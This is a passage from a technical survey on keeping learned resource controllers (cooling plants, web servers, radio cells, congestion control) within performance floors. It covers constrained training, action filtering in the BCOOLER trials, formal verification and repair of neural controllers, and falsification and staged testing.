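The policy saved from a training run can also exceed the cost limit even when the average over the run is close to it. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost. If λ starts at zero and stands at 5 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 10, the excess averaged over the run is therefore at most 5/(10 × 1,000) = 0.0005, and the policies seen in training had an average cost of at most 1.05%. But operators install only one policy, and if the cost was oscillating, they may have saved it at a peak. The task-offloading experiments in the previous section show that this is a practical concern, since only 1 of 10 training runs met a limit known to be achievable. Operators should freeze several candidate policies and test each on fresh data.

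Designers can get closer to enforcing a hard floor in several ways. They can give the policy a record of its past breaches as input, discard risky actions before one is chosen, or tie the controller to a baseline. They can also use certificates as a training signal, which the next section covers alongside proofs.

### Carrying past breaches in the state

A policy whose only input is the current load cannot act differently once its server has used up its allowance. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining allowance to the state. Each step's constraint cost is subtracted from it, and once it falls below zero, every further step incurs a large fixed penalty. The specification allows each web server 20 breaches in any 28 days, which is looser than the fleet's limit of 1 window in 1,000, or about 8 breaches over the same period. If a server's policy took the number of breaches left as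 an input, it could lower the frequency further when most of the 20 remained and would keep to full frequency when none did.

In a simulated pendulum task, policies trained this way stayed within budget in every test run, while CPO and Lagrangian policies exceeded it in some. In a harder robot simulation, a few of their runs still exceeded it. Including the allowance in the state also improved performance. When Sootla and colleagues removed it but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. Their method does not prevent policies from exceeding the budget during training.

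*Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to radio equipment. A reward machine is a small automaton that moves between numbered states as events occur and sets the reward according to its current state. The paper simulates a base station with four radio units, each of which can stay active or enter one of four sleep modes lasting between 71 microseconds and one second. One reward machine tracks dropped packets and another tracks data rate.

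Each machine has states numbered from 0 to L. If the share of dropped packets exceeds its limit by ρ, the machine moves up L × ρ states, rounded to a whole number. If the share is below the limit, the machine moves down. The penalty is the state number divided by L. With L = 100, an excess of 3 percentage points moves the machine up three states. With L = 10, the same excess gives 0.3, which rounds to zero, so the machine stays in the same state.

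That may help explain their results. The agent with L = 100 saved the most energy while operating close to the limits. The agent with L = 10 was more cautious than one trained with Lagrange multipliers. According to Levina and colleagues, the finer memory let the agent accept temporary violations in difficult conditions to save more energy overall.

This result only partly helps an operator with a hard floor, because the limits were still averages over time and the better memory let the agent use more of what they allowed. Memory enforces a strict floor only if the designers build a strict limit, such as a cap on breaches per server, into what the machine counts.

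### Discarding actions that are likely to breach

A different approach checks each possible action before the controller takes it. BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind and Google tested with the building-equipment company Trane, works this way. It runs a chiller plant, the machinery that cools the water for a large building's air conditioning. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it chooses 12 settings every five minutes:

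1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and 24 sensor readings that have limits, looking 15 minutes ahead.
3. It discards any combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation, measured across the ten networks, goes past a limit.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar allowance for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tries a promising but less certain one in order to learn.

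Suppose the supply water may not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the networks predict an average of 44.6 °F for a combination. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the average plus one standard deviation is 44.9 °F, and the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.5 °F, the total is 45.1 °F, and BCOOLER discards the combination.

BCOOLER never violates the 59 limits on settings, because a program can check each setting exactly before sending it. Whether it meets the other 24 depends on the weather, the occupants and the machinery, so the filter can enforce them only as well as the networks predict. Its margin of one standard deviation is thin. If real readings were normally distributed around the average prediction with that spread, an action right at the cut-off would breach its limit 16% of the time. The spread also measures only how much the networks' predictions differ, and all ten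 can share the same error. Searching 100,000 combinations for the lowest predicted energy use makes this worse, because the search tends to select combinations whose risk the networks underestimate.

Luo and colleagues had a severe version of this problem. The hand-written controller had nearly always made the same choices, so networks trained on its records learned to predict from the weather and load and to ignore the settings. A filter built on such networks would pass every combination of settings or reject them all. The team wrote tests of whether predictions responded correctly to each setting, reduced the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50, and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

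They chose filtering over a penalty because they found it very hard to get usable penalty values from the people involved. Filtering also has a clear fallback when nothing passes, which is to return control to the old controller. A shield, discussed under runtime monitoring, performs a similar check in a separate program.

### The live BCOOLER trials

Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER alternated daily with Trane's hand-written controller. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not be counted towards the other, and compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

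BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the hand-written controller at one site and 13% less at the other, which Rawat identifies as the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the hand-written controller before the trials, so it was a fairly demanding baseline. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. BCOOLER had fewer ways to save energy when the plant ran near capacity, which is also when a cooling floor is hardest to maintain.

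Several layers protected the equipment. Besides the 59 limits on settings, hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, partly because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours. The building's own management system checked every command and could change it. The old controller took over automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, and staff could switch BCOOLER off at any time. An operator then had to turn it back on by hand.

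The evidence on comfort is weaker. Luo and colleagues state that occupants were as comfortable as before, on the grounds that BCOOLER respected the building managers' limits. For one site, they show how often it met each of the 24 limits on sensor readings, averaged over the three-month trial. It met them most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This supports the claim that BCOOLER met a floor set relative to the old controller's performance, but the average can hide a few afternoons when it often missed the limits. Readings from a chiller plant are also only an indirect measure of comfort in the rooms.

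The limits also changed during the trials. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, and at times the limits conflicted so that no action could satisfy them all. The engineers worked with Trane to relax them, which was probably sensible because nobody had needed to write such limits down before. But some of the compliance then came from the looser limits, so an operator who repeats such a trial should record each change and also report results against the original limits.

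Rawat, writing in March 2026, still describes the BCOOLER evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Reinforcement learning has since been used to control live cooling systems elsewhere, including at the production data centre listed in the opening section.

### Floors relative to a baseline

A controller can also build up enough reward to experiment without falling below its performance floor. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards, and its choice does not affect later rounds. A conservative bandit must also keep its total reward after every round above a fixed share of what a known baseline would have received by then.

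Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and the program must always keep at least 90% of the baseline's total. After 50 baseline rounds, the program has earned 50. If it then tries an option that earns nothing for 5 rounds, it still has 50 where the baseline would have 55, or 90.9%. A sixth such round would bring it to 50 out of 56, or 89.3%, which breaks the floor. The program needs at least 9 baseline rounds before it can risk even one round that earns nothing.

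An option that earns 0.8 can be tried much more often, because each round falls only 0.1 short of the required 0.9. The same 50 rounds allow 50 trials of it. These values are unknown at first, so the program has to assume the worst case. As results come in, it can replace that assumption with a cautious estimate and experiment more freely.

For the web servers, the relative floor could allow the share of slow requests to exceed the baseline's 0.03% by 0.2 percentage points per window, with any unused allowance carrying over. Trying a frequency that might make 5% of requests slow for one window would use 4.97 points, so the server must first run on the baseline for 24 windows, or two hours.

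Unlike an average limit on the final policy, this floor holds throughout learning. Its weakness is that credit accumulates, so after 10,000 baseline rounds the program in the example could earn nothing for 1,111 rounds in a row and still meet its floor. Measuring the floor over a rolling period, like the 28 days in the web servers' specification, caps the credit. Like other relative floors, this one also needs some servers to stay on the baseline for comparison.

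Bandit models leave out lasting effects, but most controllers' actions have them. A building that has warmed up stays warm for an hour after the old controller takes over again, and a server with a long queue needs time to clear it. Anytime-competitive reinforcement learning, which addresses such problems, requires that the cumulative cost at every step of every run stay within a set margin of a baseline policy's. Before each action, the controller therefore has to reserve enough of the margin to cover the cost of recovering under the baseline. The guarantee depends on a sound estimate of how long the damage from one bad action can last.

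### A constrained controller for radio cells

*SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (Kumar, 2026) combines Lagrange multipliers with a partly relative floor. All results come from a simulation of seven radio cells. Once a second, the controller sets each cell to active, light sleep or deep sleep, which use 100%, 60% and 30% of full power and provide 100%, 70% and 35% of full capacity. The controller violates the floor when the delay exceeds a threshold, or when the data rate falls too far below what cells that never sleep would deliver.

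Kumar trained the controller on a mixture of normal and heavy traffic, then tested it on a kind of burst that was not in the training data. The table shows energy use on the study's own scale, with the violation rate in brackets. The second threshold rule uses separate thresholds for sleeping and waking, so cells switch less often.

| Traffic | Always on | Threshold rule | Rule with two thresholds | Learned controller |
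|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.857 (0%) | 0.369 (0%) | 0.355 (0.08%) | 0.502 (0.72%) |
| Heavy | 0.950 (0%) | 0.858 (0%) | 0.950 (0%) | 0.850 (0%) |
| Unseen bursts | 0.921 (0%) | 0.679 (0%) | 0.731 (0%) | 0.710 (0%) |

Compared with cells that are always on, the learned controller saved 41.4%, 10.5% and 22.9%. Kumar emphasizes these figures, but a network whose cells never sleep is an easy baseline to beat. The plain threshold rule saved 57% in normal traffic and 26% in the unseen bursts, with no violations in either. The learned controller beat this rule only in heavy traffic, by about 1%, though it switched modes less often. Its violation rate of 0.72% in normal traffic would also fail a floor like the web servers', which allows 0.1%.

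The study is more useful as a test of what the constraints contribute. Without them, the same learning algorithm violated the floor 84% of the time in normal traffic and almost always in heavy traffic. The training traffic mattered too. A constrained controller trained only on normal traffic had an energy use of 0.371 there and violated the floor 0.04% of the time, but its violation rate rose to 47% in heavy traffic and 44% in the unseen bursts. Adding heavy traffic to the training removed those violations but raised energy use in normal traffic to 0.502, which eliminated more than a quarter of the energy saving.

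## Proving properties of the trained controller

Training and testing only show how a controller behaves on the inputs it received. A neural-network verifier is a program that can check whether a property holds for every input in a stated range, even though the range contains infinitely many.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier takes the trained network, a condition on its inputs, and a description of the output that counts as a failure. For the web servers, the input condition might be that the queue of waiting requests is at least three quarters full, and the failure might be that the controller lowers the processor frequency. The verifier searches for an input that meets the condition and causes the failure, and returns any it finds as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition. It can also run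 out of time before determining whether the property holds.

Verifiers accept common file formats, so an operator can check the same property with several of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared this year's tools using the ONNX format for networks and the VNNLIB format for specifications.

The queue property concerns a single decision, so the verifier can check it without a model of the server. A floor concerns the closed loop, meaning the controller and the system it controls as they interact over time. A controller can satisfy the queue property and still miss the floor. Suppose it keeps a server at half frequency, where the server finishes 50 requests a second, while 60 arrive. The controller never violates the property because it never lowers the frequency, but the queue grows by 10 requests every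 second. To prove anything about the closed loop, the verifier also needs a model of how the queue responds to each decision and how many requests users may send.

### Interval propagation by hand

Many verifiers start from interval propagation, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take a tiny network whose input x is how full the queue is, from 0 to 1. It computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), output = −h₁ + 1.2h₂.

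A positive output lowers the frequency and a negative one raises it. The property is that the output is never positive when x is between 0.75 and 1.

Over that range, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and h₂ between 0.25 and 0.5. The output is largest when h₁ is small and h₂ is large, which gives an upper bound of −0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Because the bound is above zero, the property remains unproved. Splitting the range at 0.875 and repeating the calculation on each half settles it:

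| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.375 | −0.05 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 | −0.15 |

The network satisfies the property, since its true maximum on this range is −0.2. The single box failed to prove this because it combined the value of h₁ at x = 0.75 with the value of h₂ at x = 1, and no input produces both. Interval propagation can therefore fail to prove a true property, although any property it does prove holds.

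Splitting takes much more computation as inputs are added. Halving the range of each of 30 inputs once produces more than a billion boxes, so practical verifiers split selectively and use tighter bounds than plain intervals.

### Counterexamples in three network controllers

In early work on learned controllers of this kind, *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) checked Aurora, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which picks the resolution of each 4-second piece of a streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster.

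Several of their properties concern sequences of decisions, and they checked these with bounded model checking. They linked k copies of the network, requiring each input after the first to be one that could follow from the previous input and decision. The verifier then searched for a k-step run that violated the property.

| Controller | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it does not hold the same rate forever | No counterexample up to 10 steps |
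| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it eventually sends faster | Fails: it slows to the minimum rate and stays there |
| Aurora | It slows down when at least half its packets are lost | Fails: it holds its rate |
| Aurora | If such losses persist, it eventually slows down | No counterexample up to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | On a fast connection, it does not stay at the lowest resolution | Fails for videos of 12 to 36 seconds |
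| Pensieve | On a very slow connection, it does not stay at higher resolutions | No counterexample up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | It starts no job when the cluster is full | Fails: it tries to start one |

These results apply to variants of the published controllers. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with simpler internal functions that their verifier could handle, and made the other two controllers deterministic. They also warn that some of the original systems have hand-written checks that override bad decisions.

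The failures seem to come from the rewards. Pensieve's reward heavily penalizes stalling, and Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this is why it learned to choose low video quality on slow connections but not high quality on fast ones. Longer training did not help Aurora. The properties that held after all seven training episodes already held after the first, and the others never held. Eliyahu and colleagues propose using such a list of properties as an acceptance test before release.

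Finding no counterexample up to 8 steps is much weaker than proving that none exists at any length. Computing time limits the number of steps that can be checked. Each unit of the form max(0, z) either outputs zero or passes z on, so the number of combinations can double with every unit. Aurora has only 48 neurons, but eight linked copies have 384. For the property about persistent losses, queries of up to three steps took seconds, queries of seven or eight steps took hours, and longer ones had not finished after a day.

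### Proofs for unlimited time

Later work overcomes this limit with k-induction, which proves that a bad state never occurs by showing that none occurs in the first k steps and that any k good states in a row lead to another good state. The second check can start from any state, including states the system may never reach. Together, the two checks cover every later step.

A larger k can make a proof possible. Suppose a room must stay below 24 °C and the controller always starts full cooling at 23 °C. A room at 23.8 °C that is warming by 0.5 °C per step is in a good state, but its next state is bad, so a proof with k = 1 fails. With k = 3, the checker also includes the two earlier readings, 22.8 and 23.3 °C. The controller would have started cooling at 23.3 °C and slowed the warming, so this sequence cannot happen and no longer blocks the proof.

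*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used k-induction to show that a simulated spacecraft docking with another eventually starts moving towards its target. The paper proved that within k steps either the spacecraft's distance to the target or its speed falls by at least a fixed amount. Speed cannot fall below zero, so the distance must eventually shrink.

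The original controller failed this test because it sometimes flew steadily away from the target before turning round. To get a proof, Mandal and colleagues cut each of its two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, replaced functions the verifier could not handle, and changed the reward to favour direct routes. They then divided the state space into 71 regions and proved the property in each, with k between 1 and 12. They did not prove that the spacecraft arrives, because they would also have had to prove that a spacecraft moving towards its target keeps getting closer.

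Barrier certificates avoid long sequences altogether. Despite the name, a barrier certificate is not itself a proof. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, and the proof consists of checking three conditions on it:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is larger than β.
- From any state where V is at most β, one step of the system leads to another such state.

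The system starts where V is at or below β and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof only has to cover one step, however long the system runs. If V must also fall by a fixed amount at every step outside the goal, V can also be used to prove that the system eventually reaches the goal. A companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), trains a second neural network to serve as V and uses it to prove that the spacecraft arrives and respects its speed limit on the way. Operators can also track V while a system runs to notice when the system drifts towards the boundary.

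For a web server, V could be the queue length. Suppose the controller acts every tenth of a second, at most 8 requests arrive in that time, and the queue must never reach 20. With β = 15, a queue of 7 requests or fewer cannot exceed 15 at the next step, whatever the controller does. If the queue holds q requests, with q between 8 and 15, the server must finish at least q − 7 of them, which is achievable because it can finish 10 at full frequency. A verifier can therefore prove the closed-loop property by checking only one decision at a time. It must show that for every q from 8 to 15, the network chooses a frequency that finishes at least q − 7 requests.

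The weak point is the assumption about arrivals. If requests arrive at random at an average of 60 per second, about 15% of tenth-of-a-second intervals will contain more than 8. The load balancer could hold back the ninth request, but the specification measures delay from arrival at the load balancer, so the wait would still count. A spacecraft follows known equations of motion, but nobody can set a reliable upper limit on how many requests users will send, which is a large part of why a response-time floor cannot be proved absolutely.

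### Canopy: a verifier inside the training loop

Canopy, a framework first called C3, uses a verifier during training, not only afterwards. It applies to congestion control, where a sender decides how much data it may have in transit at once. This amount is called the sending window and is unrelated to the 5-minute windows in the web servers' floor. A sending window that is too large makes data queue along the route, which increases delay, while one that is too small leaves part of the link's capacity unused.

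Canopy builds on Orca, a learned controller from 2020 whose neural network adjusts the sending window that Cubic, a common hand-written rule, has calculated. Canopy's researchers chose properties that any sensible sender should have:

- **High delay.** If recent queueing delays were all in the top quarter of their range, the sending window does not grow.
- **Low delay.** If they were all in the bottom quarter, the sending window does not shrink.
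- **Robustness.** An error of up to 5% in the measured delay changes the sending window by at most 1%.

At each training step, the program splits the delay range into five pieces and propagates each through the network as an interval. It scores the result by the share of the output interval that the property allows. In the tiny network above, the single box gave outputs from −0.7 to 0.1. The property allows values up to zero, so the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Unlike a verdict of "unproved", this score rises as the network gets closer to satisfying the property. The training reward combines this score, weighted 0.25, with Orca's usual reward, weighted 0.75.

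Like other weighted sums, this guarantees nothing on its own, so the researchers measure how much of the property the finished controller satisfies. In their comparison with Orca, Orca's verifier score fell as its ordinary reward rose in training, which supports the argument that optimization leads towards the floor.

The figures below come from the first version, C3, which the researchers trained separately for the delay properties and for robustness. They ran it on 22 recorded or artificial patterns of link capacity. At every step, the verifier divided the range being checked into 50 pieces and tried to prove the property on each. A step counts as certified only if all 50 proofs succeed.

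| Measure | C3 | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces proved, high delay | 54–69% | 24–44% |
| Pieces proved, low delay | 67–75% | 14–43% |
| Certified steps, high delay | 50–66% | Lower by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Certified steps, low delay | 62–71% | Lower by a factor of 1.8 to 6.5 |
| Certified steps, robustness | 44–70% | Under 5% |

C3 performed better than Orca in most respects. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. It used slightly more of the available capacity when buffers were small, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers. When random errors of up to 5% were added to the delay readings, Orca's utilization fell by up to 18%, while that of the controller trained for robustness fell by at most 2%. Raising the weight on the verifier's score from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced delay by a further 42%, but also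 reduced utilization by 10.1%. Verification made training nearly five times slower.

### From certified steps to a floor

Certifying 60% of a controller's steps falls far short of showing that it meets a floor. If the web servers' controller made only one decision per window and the verifier certified 60% of them, 115,200 windows a day would have no proof, while the floor allows 288 breaches. The uncertified decisions are not necessarily bad. Interval propagation may have failed to certify a sound decision, as in the hand-worked example, and the delay may have been outside the range the property covers. The share of certified steps therefore cannot be converted into a breach rate.

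Each certificate also covers a narrow set of inputs. Canopy's verifier checks every delay in a range but keeps the network's other inputs at the values just observed, so the certificate holds only for those values. Situations that never came up in the tests may have no certificate.

More importantly, these properties are weaker than a floor. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip and a sender has a window of 10. If the sender keeps its window at 10 forever, delay stays low and the low-delay property holds, but the sender uses only a tenth of the link. A throughput floor would require the window to grow. The same gap appears in C3's results on real-world recordings with large buffers, where it had 6.5 times as many certified steps as Orca for one of the delay properties but used less of the capacity.

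Proving local properties rules out failures engineers already know about. The Aurora variant reduced its rate to the minimum on a perfect network and stayed there. A proof of the low-delay property for all inputs would exclude that behaviour, even in cases testers would not think to try. A counterexample is also useful because it identifies a situation in which a hand-written rule should override the network.

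This defence is sound, but it applies only to complete proofs. A network that satisfies the low-delay property on 70% of steps might still have Aurora's fault on the rest. Simple rules may not need a proof. For example, the web servers' specification requires full frequency above 75 requests a second. A verifier could check that the network complies, but one line of ordinary code after the network would enforce the rule. BCOOLER's limits on settings work this way. Proofs are more useful for properties that no single override can enforce, such as the queue condition in the barrier example, where each decision has to leave the next one enough room.

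### Repairing a controller that fails verification

An engineer who receives a counterexample has to fix the controller, and the obvious fixes have drawbacks. Blocking the last action before the failure may come too late, because a car going too fast will hit the obstacle even if it brakes. Retraining changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new faults. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) proposes ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions responsible for the failure.

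It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each:

1. Starting from all permitted initial states, the program calculates every state the system could reach, one step at a time. It rounds outwards, so it may include states that cannot occur but never omits one that can.
2. If some of those states lead to an unsafe one, it searches for other actions that avoid this.
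3. If no action helps, it goes back one step and searches again, now requiring a safe path that is one step longer.
4. A solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements collected so far, preferring small changes.
5. The program applies the patch and repeats the calculation from the earliest step it affects.

The procedure returns either a repaired controller or "unknown". A repaired controller is provably safe for the stated number of steps, or for all time if the set of reachable states stops growing.

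In a simulated cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues repaired all five of their trained controllers and proved that none would ever hit the car in front. Given only the definition of a collision, the method took about 19 seconds and changed roughly 13% of the controller's behaviour. When also given the set of states in which a crash is already unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8%. Retraining the same type of controller on the verifier's counterexamples, with that extra information, changed 97%. Average reward in this task rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repairs.

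Another simulated car completed 1,000 test runs safely, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The repair changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the tests had missed a rare danger or the outward rounding had produced a false alarm, a common difficulty with failed proofs. It is usually reasonable for an operator to accept a small repair to obtain a certificate, even if the repair is unnecessary.

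Applying this to resource controllers would take considerable work. The tasks have few dimensions and known equations of motion, and the search takes a lot of computation when a mistake causes harm only many steps later. Cooling plants may be the best candidates, because heat follows physical laws and a chiller's limits are known, while web traffic has no comparable equations.

### Whether readable code is easier to prove

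A controller can also take the form of a short program or a decision tree, which makes single decisions easier to check. For example, a reader can see that the rule "if the queue is more than three quarters full, set full frequency" never lowers the frequency when the queue is that long. Eliyahu and colleagues mention research that replaces a policy with a decision tree for this reason.

However, code is easier to verify when its structure is simple, even if people cannot read it. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired are Boolean circuits made of small lookup tables, which few people could follow. They are easy to analyse because each cell has exactly one action, so the verifier does not have to bound a network's output over a range. In the cruise-control task, ReachECO took 2 seconds to verify and repair the controller, while a loop of verification and retraining took about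 1,760 seconds on a conventional network. The comparison is rough, since the tools and repair methods also differed. Similarly, shrinking the spacecraft network made a proof practical without making the network any more readable.

Readability helps much less with verifying the closed loop. Hand-written congestion controllers are readable code, yet researchers had to build a dedicated search tool, CCAC, to find network behaviour that breaks them. When CCAC finds a failure, engineers still do not know how to change the controller, or whether any controller could meet the requirement on such a network. The difficulty comes from the range of ways the network can behave, which rewriting the controller does not reduce.

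An operator should therefore choose the simplest controller that saves enough, which in the radio-cell simulation was often a threshold rule. If engineers cannot prove that the closed loop respects the floor, they can still search for conditions under which performance falls below it, a method Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

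## Testing in simulation and in staged release

Tests do two jobs that need different inputs. To find breaches, engineers choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble. To estimate how often breaches happen, they need inputs that resemble real operation. They usually start in a simulator, where a breach harms nobody, and then let the controller act on a growing share of the real system:

1. Reproduce normal behaviour in the simulator.
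2. Search for inputs that cause a breach.
3. Change the conditions, for example by delaying measurements or making the load burstier.
4. Compare the controller with the one that operators would really run in its place.
5. Release it in stages, with a stopping rule fixed in advance.

### Reproducing normal behaviour

For the web servers, engineers would replay a recorded day of traffic in the simulator under the baseline controller and compare power and slow requests in each window with what the real servers recorded. Khilji and colleagues call such a check a reproduction gate, and they set its tolerance before running any other test. They allowed an error of 15% when they reproduced the scaling controller published by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, and their results were within 0.36% of the published values on all six measures.

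The gate used by Khilji and colleagues also exposed a mistake that would have invalidated their later results. Rossi's controller keeps learning while it runs, and when they froze it, its cost rose from 204 to 609 units and it failed the gate. An operator who plans to install a frozen policy therefore has to test it frozen.

A simulator that matches real servers under the baseline controller may still be wrong at the lower frequencies the learned controller uses. In the queue model used earlier, with 60 requests a second, 1% of requests are slow on a server at 83% of full frequency. In a simulator that overstates the server's speed by 3%, the share would be 0.6%. At full frequency, the same error changes the share from 0.03% to 0.02%, a difference too small to notice. Engineers should also calibrate the simulator against a few real servers running at fixed lower frequencies.

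A simulator also cannot produce failures that its formulas leave out. The simulator in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* calculates delay mainly from the number of requests per copy of the service, so, as the paper notes, it may miss delays caused by failing machines or by other customers' programs on the same hardware.

### Falsification

In falsification, an optimizer searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. It proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the robustness score, or safety margin. The optimizer then changes the input to try to bring the score below zero, which would mean the system has violated the specification.

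Suppose a faulty policy sets each web server to finish 25 more requests a second than arrived in the previous window. With a steady load, 0.67% of requests are slow, and the score is +0.33 percentage points. When the optimizer increases the load by one request a second between windows, the score falls to +0.18. An increase of two brings the score just below zero, and an increase of five brings it to −0.83. A pass/fail result would have been the same for the first two attempts, so it would not have shown the optimizer that the second was closer to failing.

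*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at only the first three points gives a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds, for a score of about +0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which breaks the speed requirement.

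Random testing almost never finds this input, because it has to draw several high throttle values and little braking at once. In the 2025 round of a yearly competition for search tools, random sampling found no breach in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best tool found one in every run, after about five simulations on average. Random sampling also found no breach for five of the other 20 specifications that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used, while the best tool found one every time.

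One paper proposes a search method that uses a language model as the optimizer. The model reads the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the moment at which the score was lowest. For six specifications, it found a breach with its first simulation in all ten runs. A purely numerical method could hardly do this, because it has no earlier results to guide its first simulation. The language model method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 specifications. But for one specification of a neural-network controller, it found a breach in only one of ten runs, with a limit of 100 simulations per run, while random sampling found one in every run after about 39 simulations. An operator should therefore use more than one search method, including random sampling.

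A breach found this way does not show that the web servers miss their floor, because the floor allows 1 breach in 1,000 windows. Engineers can limit the search to load changes that have occurred before, or score a whole simulated day by its share of windows in breach. They must also exclude the searched inputs from any estimate of the breach rate, because the optimizer selected them for poor performance.

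### Searching for weak points in a trained policy

A search can also start from situations where one wrong action can cause failure. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates this on agents trained to play *Super Mario Bros.* A program first looks for any sequence of actions that completes the level, backing up whenever the character dies. The points just before it backs up are boundary states, where survival is still possible but some action makes failure certain. The tester puts the agent into each boundary state, lets it play 40 steps, repeats this ten times and counts the failures.

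Every agent failed some of these tests. The safest failed about 10% of the basic set and the least safe about 38%. Tests that began slightly before or after a boundary state exposed failures that the basic set missed. Agents with higher rewards tended to fail less often, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.7), so a high average reward did not guarantee good behaviour near boundary states.

A second set of tests checks performance. A genetic algorithm randomly changes the successful sequence and keeps versions that reach new situations and still make progress. This puts the agent in situations it may never have seen. For a web server, a boundary state would be a queue so long that only full frequency can clear it in time. The tester would start the server with that queue and check whether the policy chooses full frequency.

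*Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for reinforcement learning, describes how machine-learning models can guide such searches towards faulty behaviour. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, train a model of this kind on the log of the agent's own training. It predicts how an episode would unfold from a given starting configuration, so the search can examine thousands of configurations and run only the most promising in the real simulator. They allowed each method 50 simulator runs per task and counted failures that the training log did not already contain:

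| Task | DreamTest | Best rival model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving on a winding road | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing of the parking agent found 0.5 new failures in 50 runs.

A training log records what the agent did at the time, but the agent may have improved or got worse since. Xu and colleagues reran the logged configurations with the final agent, and the outcome changed in 2% to 10% of them. In the parking task, the final agent passed more than half of the configurations recorded as failures, but failed 20 that had previously passed. Operators should therefore rerun their list of known failures after every retraining.

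None of these tasks involves a resource controller, so the counts do not apply to one. The method should still apply, because fleet simulators are also slow and training a controller also produces a log.

### Changing the conditions

A controller that does well under its training conditions may do worse when they change. Golla and colleagues simulated systems that send tasks to nearby servers or a distant cloud, and changed the smallest system in five ways. They lengthened the wait for each queued task, slowed the servers, added background traffic, made its timing random, and let the cloud meet one of the deadlines half the time. They recalculated the lowest possible cost after each change.

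Without retraining, the learned agents ended 6% to 27% above the new optimum, and a tuned hand-written rule ended 6% to 16% above it. The agents mostly beat the rule under two of the five changes and never under the other three. Even the policy that had been exactly optimal for the original system was up to 23% above the new optimum. Controllers that were not learned can therefore also perform poorly when conditions change, and a test means little unless the comparison controller faces the same change.

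### Nine predictions about three learned systems

Khilji and colleagues made this comparison for three of the best-known learned controllers in computing: the job scheduler DeepRM (2016), Rossi's scaling controller, and Decima (2019), which schedules data-processing jobs whose parts depend on one another. Researchers often say such controllers are not used in production because they cope badly with real conditions, and Khilji and colleagues wanted to know whether the evidence supports this.

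They predicted that each learned controller would do worse than a hand-written one under each of three disturbances:

- **Delayed telemetry.** The controller acts on old readings of load and usage, 10 seconds old in Rossi's case.
- **Heavy-tailed load.** A few tasks are enormous. For DeepRM and Rossi's controller, 1 task in 1,000 takes at least 100 times as long as the shortest.
- **Adversarial noise.** Small errors in the learned controller's inputs, chosen to change its decision. The hand-written controller still sees the true values.

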